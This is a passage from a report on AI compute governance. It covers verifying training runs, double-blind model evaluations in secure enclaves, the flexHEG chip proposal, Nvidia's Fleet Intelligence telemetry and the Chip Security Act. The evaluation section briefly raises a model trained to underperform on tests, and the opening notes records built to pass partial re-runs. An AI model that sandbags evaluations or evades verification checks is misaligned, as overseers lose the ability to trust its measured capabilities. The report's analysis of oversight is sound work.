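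Suppose the record has 1,000 parts, of which 20 are false. Re-running 100 parts chosen at random finds at least one false part about 88% of the time, using a tenth of the original computation. If only one part is false, the chance falls to 10%. Detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is another unsolved problem that Baker and colleagues list.

The hashes reveal almost nothing, but whoever re-runs part of the training needs access to the developer's weights, data and code. Shavit therefore suggests re-running it on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier learns only whether the record passed the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order" between rival states. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would remove the need for such a cluster, but Shavit considered these proofs too inefficient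 for training on this scale.

### Testing a model without seeing it

None of these methods measures what a model can do. A regulator who wants to know whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, has to test it. The developer does not want to share the weights, and the regulator does not want to share the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. In a confidential evaluation, the weights and questions are loaded into a TEE, which releases only the result.

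Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The pilot had four steps:

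1. Each side provided a mock version of its material, in the right format but with invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the mock versions.
3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and could check the attestation of a TEE with an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.
4. The real model and questions went into the TEE over encrypted connections. The researcher received the result, and the TEE shut down.

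The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way, but not that the method could protect a valuable model. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither side had put in anything confidential. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

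*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and, in a second test, from Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Each side can also black out parts of its code, but those parts may call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE.

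The secrecy holds only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against a user. In these tests Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators had to rely on the hardware to keep out the company they were testing. That may be reasonable between willing partners, but a regulator testing a developer it distrusts would want the machine hosted elsewhere, or much better protection against physical attack.

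To check that the developer submitted the right model, a regulator could also require the TEE to confirm that the tested weights have the same hash as the weights in use. The score could still mislead if the developer had trained the model to do badly on such tests. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The US government is also looking into the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the agency's AI centre.

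### The flexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposal to build all of these functions into one device. David Dalrymple came up with the concept, and Petrie and colleagues developed it for ARIA, a British research funding agency. FlexHEG has two physical parts and a set of rules.

The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, and it produces the receipts. It also encrypts outgoing data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Its design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it for back doors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip down.

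A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the receipts, and may also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that different parties could design and make the processor and the enclosure, which might help where no single manufacturer has everyone's trust.

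The rules are software, and the owner or an outside authority can update them. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would have this power, and the choice matters a great deal:

- In a verification-only device, the owner decides which claims to prove, although a government may demand some by law.
- With a binding commitment, the owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early.
- With an enforced ruleset, the device blocks forbidden work, and changes need signatures from a group of states.
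- With an operating licence, the chip stops or loses functions unless an authority keeps renewing its permission.

The device could also refuse to run unless its owner installed an update every three months or so. To limit the power this gives to whoever signs the updates, Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing some uses, such as work on small clusters, even after a licence expires.

Dalrymple's original idea was more private. The chip would enforce agreed rules by itself and send nothing to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and early devices would need physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

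### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Mechanisms rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, and those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. Several mechanisms appear more than once below because their versions have different ratings.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
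|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' records; workload classification with cooperative operators; rough power monitoring; trade-data analysis; physical inspection; cloud access controls; export controls; reporting of large training runs; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; power monitoring specific to AI; software location checks; chip registries; licensing based on existing TEEs; limits on cluster size through outside equipment; broader controls on chip production |
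| Requires R&D | On-chip metering; TEE attestation of workloads; proof of training; flexHEG; tamper-resistant location hardware; licensing that resists states; off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic control of training runs; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

The methods that disclose least about a chip's use are mostly in the third row. A government that wanted to act soon would have to rely on providers' records and inspections, which reveal much more about it. The taxonomy cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

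TEEs got their low rating partly because the H100 generation could not protect work spread over several chips. Asad and Grunseid's tests of training on eight B200s show that newer chips are starting to overcome this limit. But the largest runs use thousands of chips, and a hostile owner is still a problem.

### Could the meter become a surveillance tool?

A guarantee processor that can prove "less than 10²⁵ FLOP" also has access to everything it needs to produce the hourly log. Its software determines which of the two it reports, and that software can be updated. Reuel and colleagues' warning about legitimate users applies here, and O'Gara and colleagues add that surveillance could suppress those users' work.

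Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system of this kind "would have significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no single government could use the system for its own political ends. They also argue that a verification-only device gives states no new power to coerce, and that a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. They expect states to adopt such a system only if they come to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear weapons. In that case, governments would impose some form of oversight anyway, and flexHEG could make it more private.

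Requiring several signatures protects chip owners against one state acting alone, but not if the states all want more data. The argument that surveillance is already possible is weaker, because a built-in meter would make it much cheaper. Petrie and colleagues concede that early devices probably could not restrict their own future updates, so a promise never to collect hourly logs would depend on the people who sign the software. They conclude that the best way to prevent forced reporting through the chip is to allow only verification, with no forced updates. A government could still require reports by law, but owners would know what they were being asked to disclose.

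Baker and colleagues would limit verification to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. This would exempt nearly all individuals and small companies from checks on their own chip use, but verification could still affect people who use a large developer's models. To stop developers from secretly linking several models into a larger system, Petrie and colleagues consider requiring an authenticated connection between each human user and the model. If that connection used an ordinary signature, a check on the developer's chips would also create a record of who used the model and when.

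## What does NVIDIA's location and monitoring service collect?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service that data-centre operators use to monitor their GPUs, already records where chips are and how heavily they are used. Nvidia now also presents it as a tool against smuggling. By default, it keeps a more detailed record than the hourly log in the earlier training example.

### From option to requirement

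In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in. The same month, Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* announced a monitoring service that customers could choose to install. The announcement described monitoring power, temperature, faults and utilisation. It mentioned location only as a way to group machines on a dashboard, and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. The service is consistent with that statement because software on the host computer reports the data.

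Nvidia made the service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it said it would require the service for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are cloud companies that rent out GPUs. Nvidia said customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive was about to face questions in Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that Nvidia had earlier required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

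In its November release, Nvidia gave no start date or list of chip models and did not say what happens to a provider that refuses, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS will receive data outside audits. Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying chips, but Nvidia does not describe it that way in the release. "Non-US" could refer to the company or to the data centre, so it is unclear whether an American company's servers in Malaysia would be covered.

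Some companies may adopt the tool voluntarily. In November BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, who would gladly install the tool if it helped customers get approval. Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

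### From the chip to the dashboard

The customer's part of the service is the host agent, a program that runs on the server that contains the GPUs. Nvidia describes how it checks a chip in *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, and Nvidia's *Usage* guide adds the details of enrolment:

1. The operator installs the agent and enrols it with a token. The agent exchanges the token for a login credential and stores the addresses of Nvidia's servers.
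2. Once a day by default, or on demand, the GPU signs measurements of its state, as in the earlier H100 procedure, and the agent collects this evidence.
3. The agent sends the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
4. NRAS compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. Intel, whose own attestation service works alongside NRAS, calls them "golden measurements".
5. NRAS returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
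6. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download an inventory report. Since version 1.5, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the operator can also request a PDF of the report with Nvidia's digital signature.

Nvidia therefore makes the chip, supplies the reference values, runs the verifier and stores the results. Anyone who relies on a passing result, including BIS, has to trust Nvidia at every step.

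Nvidia's *Architecture* page describes readings going from the GPU through the driver and a monitoring library to the agent, which exports them. Nvidia describes a GPU signature only for the integrity measurements. The rest of the data, including serial numbers, network addresses and utilisation figures, passes through software on the operator's own machine, where a dishonest operator could change it. Nvidia's signature on the PDF proves that Nvidia issued the report, but not that the operator sent true data.

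Whether a chip can attest at all in this service depends on its generation:

| Generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin | Yes | Yes |

For the first three generations, Fleet Intelligence relies entirely on what the host reports. These generations include the H200, whose export to China BIS now reviews case by case. An H100 can sign reports when it runs as a TEE, but Fleet Intelligence does not use that ability. Nvidia does not let the service attest systems in confidential-computing mode, the setting that turns the GPU into a TEE. An operator who uses that mode to protect tenants' data therefore cannot attest the same chips with Fleet Intelligence.

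### How the service establishes location

Passing the check does not show where a GPU is. Nvidia says that customers can also use Fleet Intelligence to verify location, but it does not explain how in its release.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) goes further, reporting that the service uses server telemetry and communication delays. This fits Avellar and Grunewald's account of Nvidia's plans. Voltgrid News cites CSET's figure that delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, but that figure describes the method in general and does not come from a test of Fleet Intelligence.

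Nvidia's technical documentation covers three kinds of data that could help to locate a machine:

- **The public IP address.** It usually points to an internet provider and a rough area. However, Nvidia's *Configuration* guide lets the operator send the agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that could be in another country. Nvidia's servers would then see the connection come from the proxy's address.
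- **The compute zone.** Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes zones as groups of machines in similar locations, such as a data centre, state or country. The operator can enter the zone during enrolment or leave it out, so it is a claim and not a measurement.
- **Delays between the agent and the service.** Nvidia added measurements of these in version 1.5, but describes them as a way to monitor performance and troubleshoot.

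If Nvidia infers location from delays, it needs to time replies signed by the GPU itself, because the agent's replies locate only the host computer. The number of servers also matters, but Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide gives only a single web address for the agents' data, so it is unclear how many servers are behind that address or where they are.

A buyer of smuggled chips can also choose not to install the agent. The service may still help investigators who compare its data with sales records. If a provider bought 1,000 GPUs and only 900 report to the service, they can ask about the other 100. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery, and a visit could show whether the missing GPUs are there.

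### What the agent sends

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 kinds of information about each machine and dozens of recurring measurements, and gives a reason for collecting each. The most revealing are below.

| Data | Nvidia's reason for collecting it |
|---|---|
| Serial number and unique identifier of each GPU | Warranty, repairs, inventory and health tracking |
| Machine identifier that survives reboots | Tracking the machine over its lifetime |
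| Hardware address of each network interface; serial numbers of disks | Inventory, network mapping and diagnosis |
| Public IP address | Tracing and auditing outside access |
| Private IP address | Grouping machines on the same internal network |
| Time of last boot | Calculating uptime and detecting frequent restarts |
| GPU utilisation and memory in use | Scheduling and capacity planning |
| Activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic | Analysing deep-learning work |
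| Data sent between GPUs | Detecting imbalances and planning capacity |
| Power draw and total energy used | Billing, and seeing which "workloads or tenants" use most power |

These reasons all concern the ordinary running of a data centre, not export control. But some of the measurements give details about the work being done. The agent counts tensor-core activity separately for different number formats. Nvidia links the integer count to inference with compressed models, the half-precision count to training and inference, and the double-precision count to scientific computing. Together with power and network traffic, these counts could help a classifier guess what kind of work a tenant is doing.

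According to Nvidia, the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which excludes model weights, prompts and training data. A person who uses a chatbot on these GPUs is therefore much less exposed than the company that rents them. Their request may briefly make a GPU slightly busier, but so do everyone else's requests, and none of the listed data links the change to a name.

### How the entries become a history

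By default, the agent sends measurements every minute and an inventory every hour. Nvidia's *Settings* guide gives a default retention period of 365 days, so a GPU that runs all year can accumulate up to 525,600 readings of a single measurement. At one reading per minute, the earlier 25-day training example would produce 360 million readings of each measurement instead of six million.

Suppose that a provider in Malaysia rents out a server with eight B200s, and that Fleet Intelligence receives these invented entries:

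| Date | Public IP address registered in | Last boot | Tensor cores busy | GPU memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 March | Malaysia | 10 January | 45% | 90% |
| 21–25 March | No reports | – | – | – |
| 26 March | Indonesia | 26 March | 0% | 1% |
| 27 March–30 April | Indonesia | 26 March | 45% | 90% |

The serial numbers don't change, so someone apparently switched the server off, moved it to Indonesia and resumed similar work a day after it came back online. An export authority that had licensed the chips only for Malaysia would want to know about the move. It wouldn't need the last two columns, from which a competitor could learn that the tenant had lost nearly a week of work and then probably carried on with the same job.

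The entries are strong clues but not proof. The operator could have restarted the server in Malaysia and begun using an Indonesian proxy, and two unrelated jobs can put similar loads on a GPU.

Data from a larger fleet reveals more. If 500 such servers start, pause and stop within a minute of each other, the tenant is probably running one job on a cluster of about 4,000 GPUs. The private IP addresses may also show which servers share an internal network.

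Replacing the GPU serial numbers with pseudonyms would not prevent any of this, because the agent also sends the machine identifier, the network hardware addresses and the disk serial numbers. These would still link the data from March to the data from April.

### Protections and their limits

Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the permissive Apache licence. An operator can read the code, or write a sample of the data to a file and inspect it. The agent is also read-only, so it cannot change the host's configuration. These features help protect against hidden collection and remote interference with the chips. They do not restrict what Nvidia does with the data afterwards, because the service runs on Nvidia's computers and the agent's code covers only the customer's side. Nvidia plans to gather "anonymous signals" about faults across all customers so that it can predict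 failures.

The operator also has considerable control over what the agent sends. The settings allow an operator to:

- send measurements as rarely as once a day;
- leave out utilisation and other measurements;
- switch off the inventory or the attestation;
- unenrol the machine, which stops all exports to Nvidia.

A provider could configure the service to send inventory and attestation data but withhold most of the activity data. That would suit a location audit well, because an auditor does not need to know how busy a GPU was at a given time.

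However, Nvidia designed these settings for a voluntary service. A provider could install Fleet Intelligence, switch off both the inventory and the attestation, and prove very little. Nvidia will presumably have to set minimum settings for the providers it requires to use the service, but its November release does not include any. If the minimum is the current default, the service will collect far more from those providers than an export audit needs.

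The agent keeps its data on the host for 24 hours, and the customer decides how long Nvidia's service keeps the rest. A shorter retention period reduces what a later leak could expose, but it doesn't affect reports that somebody has already downloaded. A provider that expects an audit also has good reason to keep its records longer.

### Who can see the data

The organisation that enrols the machines can see all the data on its dashboard and, since version 1.6, can also retrieve it through a programming interface. Nvidia holds the same data because it hosts the service.

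Whoever enrols a machine in Fleet Intelligence controls its settings. Nvidia offers the service to tenants as well as owners, and tenants who enrol their rented servers can choose to share their data with their cloud provider to get faster support, according to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* guide. The November requirement, however, applies to the provider. If the provider enrols the machines, the tenant's activity goes to Nvidia whether or not the tenant agrees. Nvidia's release does not mention tenants' consent, or servers on which the tenant controls all the software.

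Stanciuc writes that the records "feed" BIS audits, which could suggest a direct connection, but Nvidia's release describes only a tool that customers use to verify their products. The simplest reading is that a provider would show BIS its records when asked. An auditor checking whether chips have moved needs their serial numbers, locations and dates, and a signed inventory report could supply much of that. Access to the full dashboard would also show BIS when each tenant's GPUs were busy and how much power they used.

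## Would mandatory chip location checks amount to surveillance?

Nvidia chooses which customers must use Fleet Intelligence, and it can change the terms. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Opponents fear that the requirement would create security holes in the chips and expose the companies that use them. Supporters consider it a modest safeguard for goods that already need an export licence.

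### The Act and its progress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the *Chip Security Act* (US Senate, 2025), in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. The Super Micro indictment had come a week earlier, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) credits it with giving the bill new urgency. In June Huizenga offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), for the annual defence bill.

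Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this route makes the Act likely to become law. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to this year's bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on 8 December, and Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the negotiated bill takes language from all three chip bills. As of 9 December, both chambers had yet to hold final votes. The negotiators may have changed the June wording, so the law could differ from the amendment described here.

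The Act changed a good deal in its first year:

| | May 2025 Senate bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Export-controlled AI chips and computers that contain them | Similar, but only products for data centres; no ordinary processors or network switches |
| Main requirement | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | A mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
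| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | 210 days for a report to Congress, 270 for draft rules, one year for final rules |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The final rules may require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Central record | BIS may record each chip's location and current end user | The same, with power to demand information from many more companies |
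| Disabling chips | The government must study ways to alter how smuggled chips work | No instruction to require a kill switch or geofencing |
| Confidentiality | A priority when requiring additional mechanisms later | A priority, along with cybersecurity, when developing enhanced mechanisms later |

The June amendment gives the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, four kinds of mechanism to choose from:

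1. regular on-site audits or inventories;
2. regular statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
3. pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
4. any other mechanism, or combination, that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

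The bill calls the statements in the second option "attestations", but a company makes them and no chip has to sign anything. An American company that uses this option must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could satisfy the Act without requiring any chip to be pinged.

This choice is older than the June text. A US House of Representatives draft of July 2025 listed audits and company statements as alternatives, but Huizenga's August 2025 amendment required location verification again. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March committee version had the same choice. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, still praised that version for "implementing location verification" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman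 Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

### Could a ping become a back door?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compared proposals for built-in chip controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US National Security Agency designed and the White House announced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and decrypt the call. Privacy groups and technology companies opposed the plan, few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

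The comparison with Clipper is weak on access to data. A Clipper key let the government decrypt calls. In a ping, the secret key need never leave the chip, and the landmark cannot use the signed reply to read the chip's memory, give it instructions or switch it off. Recent Nvidia chips already hold identity keys, so a ping would not need a new secret inside them.

A more relevant problem with Clipper emerged in 1994, when Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way for users to keep the encryption without letting the police decrypt their calls. Each call began with a block of data that the police needed for decryption, and the receiving chip accepted any block with a correct 16-bit checksum. There are only 65,536 such checksums, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. Criminals would have used this to avoid the system, while honest users would still have borne its risks.

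A skilled smuggler might likewise copy a chip's key and have another machine answer the pings. But simply taking the chip offline attracts attention because the landmark stops receiving replies, whereas a forged Clipper block looked normal until the police tried to decrypt the call.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a different risk, that attackers could use the security mechanism to get into the chips and disrupt or disable them. Any program that handles messages from outside may contain a flaw, and the owner has to open a firewall for this one. The size of the risk depends on the design, because engineers can examine a routine that accepts a short random number and returns a signature much more thoroughly than a large monitoring program. Giving the ping its own key would also be safer. If the chip used its attestation key for both jobs, anyone who stole it could pose as a genuine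 TEE and trick tenants into sending their data.

### From checking to disabling

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. Either would give the government much more power than a ping does. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy based part of its warning on the Senate bill's requirement to study ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips. The June amendment no longer mentions that study or the one on workload verification that the Senate bill also required.

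The protection in the June amendment is still weaker than a ban. Under the amendment, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. Commerce therefore does not have to require them, but the clause does not clearly prevent it from doing so under other powers, which the same list of clauses leaves intact. The hardware clause works the same way for location checks that need physical changes to a chip.

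Foster already wants to go further. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review about plans for a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview. Such a requirement would control chips much more tightly than having them answer pings. Opponents therefore have some reason to worry that a location requirement will lead to stronger measures, but the ping itself would not provide a way to disable a chip. Congress would have to add that separately, and it could do so with or without an earlier location law.

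### Is it feasible, and is it needed?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

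This is a second-hand account from a politician who wants the bill to pass, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's work on its own delay-based check also suggest that a simple ping is feasible. It is fairer to call the ping "untested" than "infeasible", because nobody has published a large trial against people who were trying to cheat. Even if Nvidia's engineers built one, it might fail to catch many smugglers.

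The wording of the Act also weakens the objection. Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, and it can use audits where pings do not work. The Secretary of Commerce can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and meet two other conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, strengthened the case for some kind of check before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but under questioning from Scott, the committee's chairman, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. If both statements are true, a manufacturer can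 follow the present rules and its chips can still end up in China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to back the package.

The testimony does not show that pings would have caught those computers. The June amendment's main requirement applies when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so chips already smuggled into China would probably never get the mechanism. A ping also cannot detect a Chinese developer who rents a chip over the internet if the chip stays in its approved data centre. According to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott raised this problem too, citing reports of such access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. To find those customers, a regulator would need to know who uses the chips,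 which is more intrusive than knowing where the chips are.

### Trust abroad

The Act had consequences abroad while it was still a proposal. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control.

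A year later, China's government criticised the plan to put three chip measures in the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Its objections show that a rival government can use the proposal to discourage buyers, even if the technology is harmless. They are not good evidence that a ping is dangerous, because China wants to buy fewer American chips and develop its own.

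Customers in friendly countries matter more, because most of the checks would apply to them. They have reasons to be wary besides the ping itself. The requirements cover only chips outside the United States, the record would belong to a US agency, and the Secretary of Commerce could add any country to the list of destinations of concern. A Malaysian operator might accept a timed signature and still object to a foreign government's list of its equipment.

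In return, supporters can offer these customers the prospect of looser export rules and larger, faster shipments. The Senate bill expressed hope that chip security would allow both, and the June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend where rules could be relaxed. This might persuade companies in the countries for which BIS began requiring licences in November to accept the checks. The amendment also requires Commerce to work out how the rules can apply in countries whose laws protect data or require companies to keep it in the country. Customers' trust in the system will depend heavily on where the records go and who can demand them.

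### What the records could expose

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also fears that attackers could obtain the locations of chips in government, military and infrastructure systems, noting that manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. A single ping would give an attacker little more than a rough distance, and an attacker who has already broken into a server can often locate it by other means.

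A central list would be a much more valuable target, because one theft could expose the inventories of every operator abroad. An enemy planning sabotage could learn where the chips are from the list, without attacking the chips themselves. This objection is strong, but it concerns how the results are stored, since a list compiled entirely from paper inventories would create the same target.

BIS would learn less from routine checks than this suggests, because a licence application already names the recipient and destination. A passed check mostly confirms that nothing has changed. The new risk comes from collecting the information in one place, keeping it up to date and letting more parties handle it, including companies that run landmarks and may never have seen the licence.

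Removing pings from the Act could also make it more intrusive. An auditor learns the exact address, walks through the building and may see how the operator has arranged its equipment. Rehman objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, so an operator that knows the date can prepare for them. Surprise visits would be harder to prepare for but would disturb the operator more. Company statements disclose less to BIS, but they suit American cloud companies best. A foreign company that Commerce does not consider reliable, and that does not want to hand control of its chips to an American company, would have to accept audits, pings or some new method, and a coarse ping could be the most private option available to it.

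### Companies, tenants and individuals

Supporters also argue that chip location checks are a form of inventory, not surveillance, because the location of a chip in a data centre doesn't reveal where a person lives, sees a doctor or attends a protest. European data protection law protects living people, not companies, and governments already require companies to say where they will send controlled goods.

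That is right about the ping and most individuals, but it is less convincing about tenants. The record in the June amendment would include each chip's "current end-user", which the amendment does not define. Under US export rules, the end-user of a rented GPU would usually be the cloud operator that received the chip. If BIS took the term to include tenants, the record would show who was renting which chips and would change with every new contract. A small research group or a start-up with one founder could then appear in a government record that began as a list of hardware. BIS already asks companies to identify certain remote customers when they apply to export H200s to China.

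Another argument is that companies already track their own chips. Many operators need to know where their equipment is for repairs and insurance, and some already use Fleet Intelligence. This shows that location checks are compatible with running a data centre, but owners may still care who else sees the results. Reber drew this distinction in 2025, when Nvidia objected to built-in controls but not to optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia's position is now harder to defend on those grounds, because it plans to require Fleet Intelligence for some providers.

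The government could also use existing tracking data for its record. The June amendment would let Commerce demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or distributing an exported chip. That would include Nvidia, which designs and sells the chips. If Nvidia already had their locations, Commerce would not have to wait for a new ping network. Commerce could ask only for what it needs to maintain the record, which should exclude utilisation figures and power readings.

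### How much would BIS receive?

Two provisions of the June amendment would produce very different amounts of data. The optional reporting duty would apply only when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of countries of concern, and companies would first get reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. The enforcement powers would let BIS keep a record of the location and current end user of every exported covered chip.

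Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and a verifier checks each one daily, producing 3.65 million results a year. If one check in a thousand fails by chance and nobody repeats it, BIS would receive 3,650 results a year under the reporting duty, or about ten a day. A quick second check would remove most of these. If BIS instead asked for the full record of the same pings, it could receive all 3.65 million results, which would amount to continuous monitoring of the company.

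The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does not seem to expect BIS to run such a system itself. Its cost estimate for the March committee version of the bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), allows for ten extra employees, at a total cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. They would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate includes no landmark network, which suggests that companies would run any pings and hold the raw results. Ten people could not track hundreds of thousands of chips by hand, but they could search a database filled by companies.

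The confidentiality provisions do little to limit that database. The duty to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity applies to the enhanced mechanisms that Commerce may require some years later. For the first set, Commerce only has to consult privacy experts, among others, and seek comments on how organisations should share information securely. The amendment also applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls. Those rules keep material such as licence applications and investigation evidence from the public unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest, but they don't limit what BIS may collect.

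The amendment does not limit how precise a location may be or how often a verifier may check it, and it sets no deadline for deleting old results. Commerce could add all three limits to the draft rules, which would be due 270 days after the Act became law.

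## How can a credential be valid without identifying its holder?

A verifier can build up a record of each chip because the chip signs with its own key, which the verifier has to know. With an anonymous credential, the verifier needs only the issuer's public key, which is the same for every holder. The credential could still reveal the holder, because anyone who sees the same signed data twice can match the two copies. Cryptographers avoid this either by hiding the credential from the issuer during signing or by never showing it to the verifier.

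### Signing without seeing

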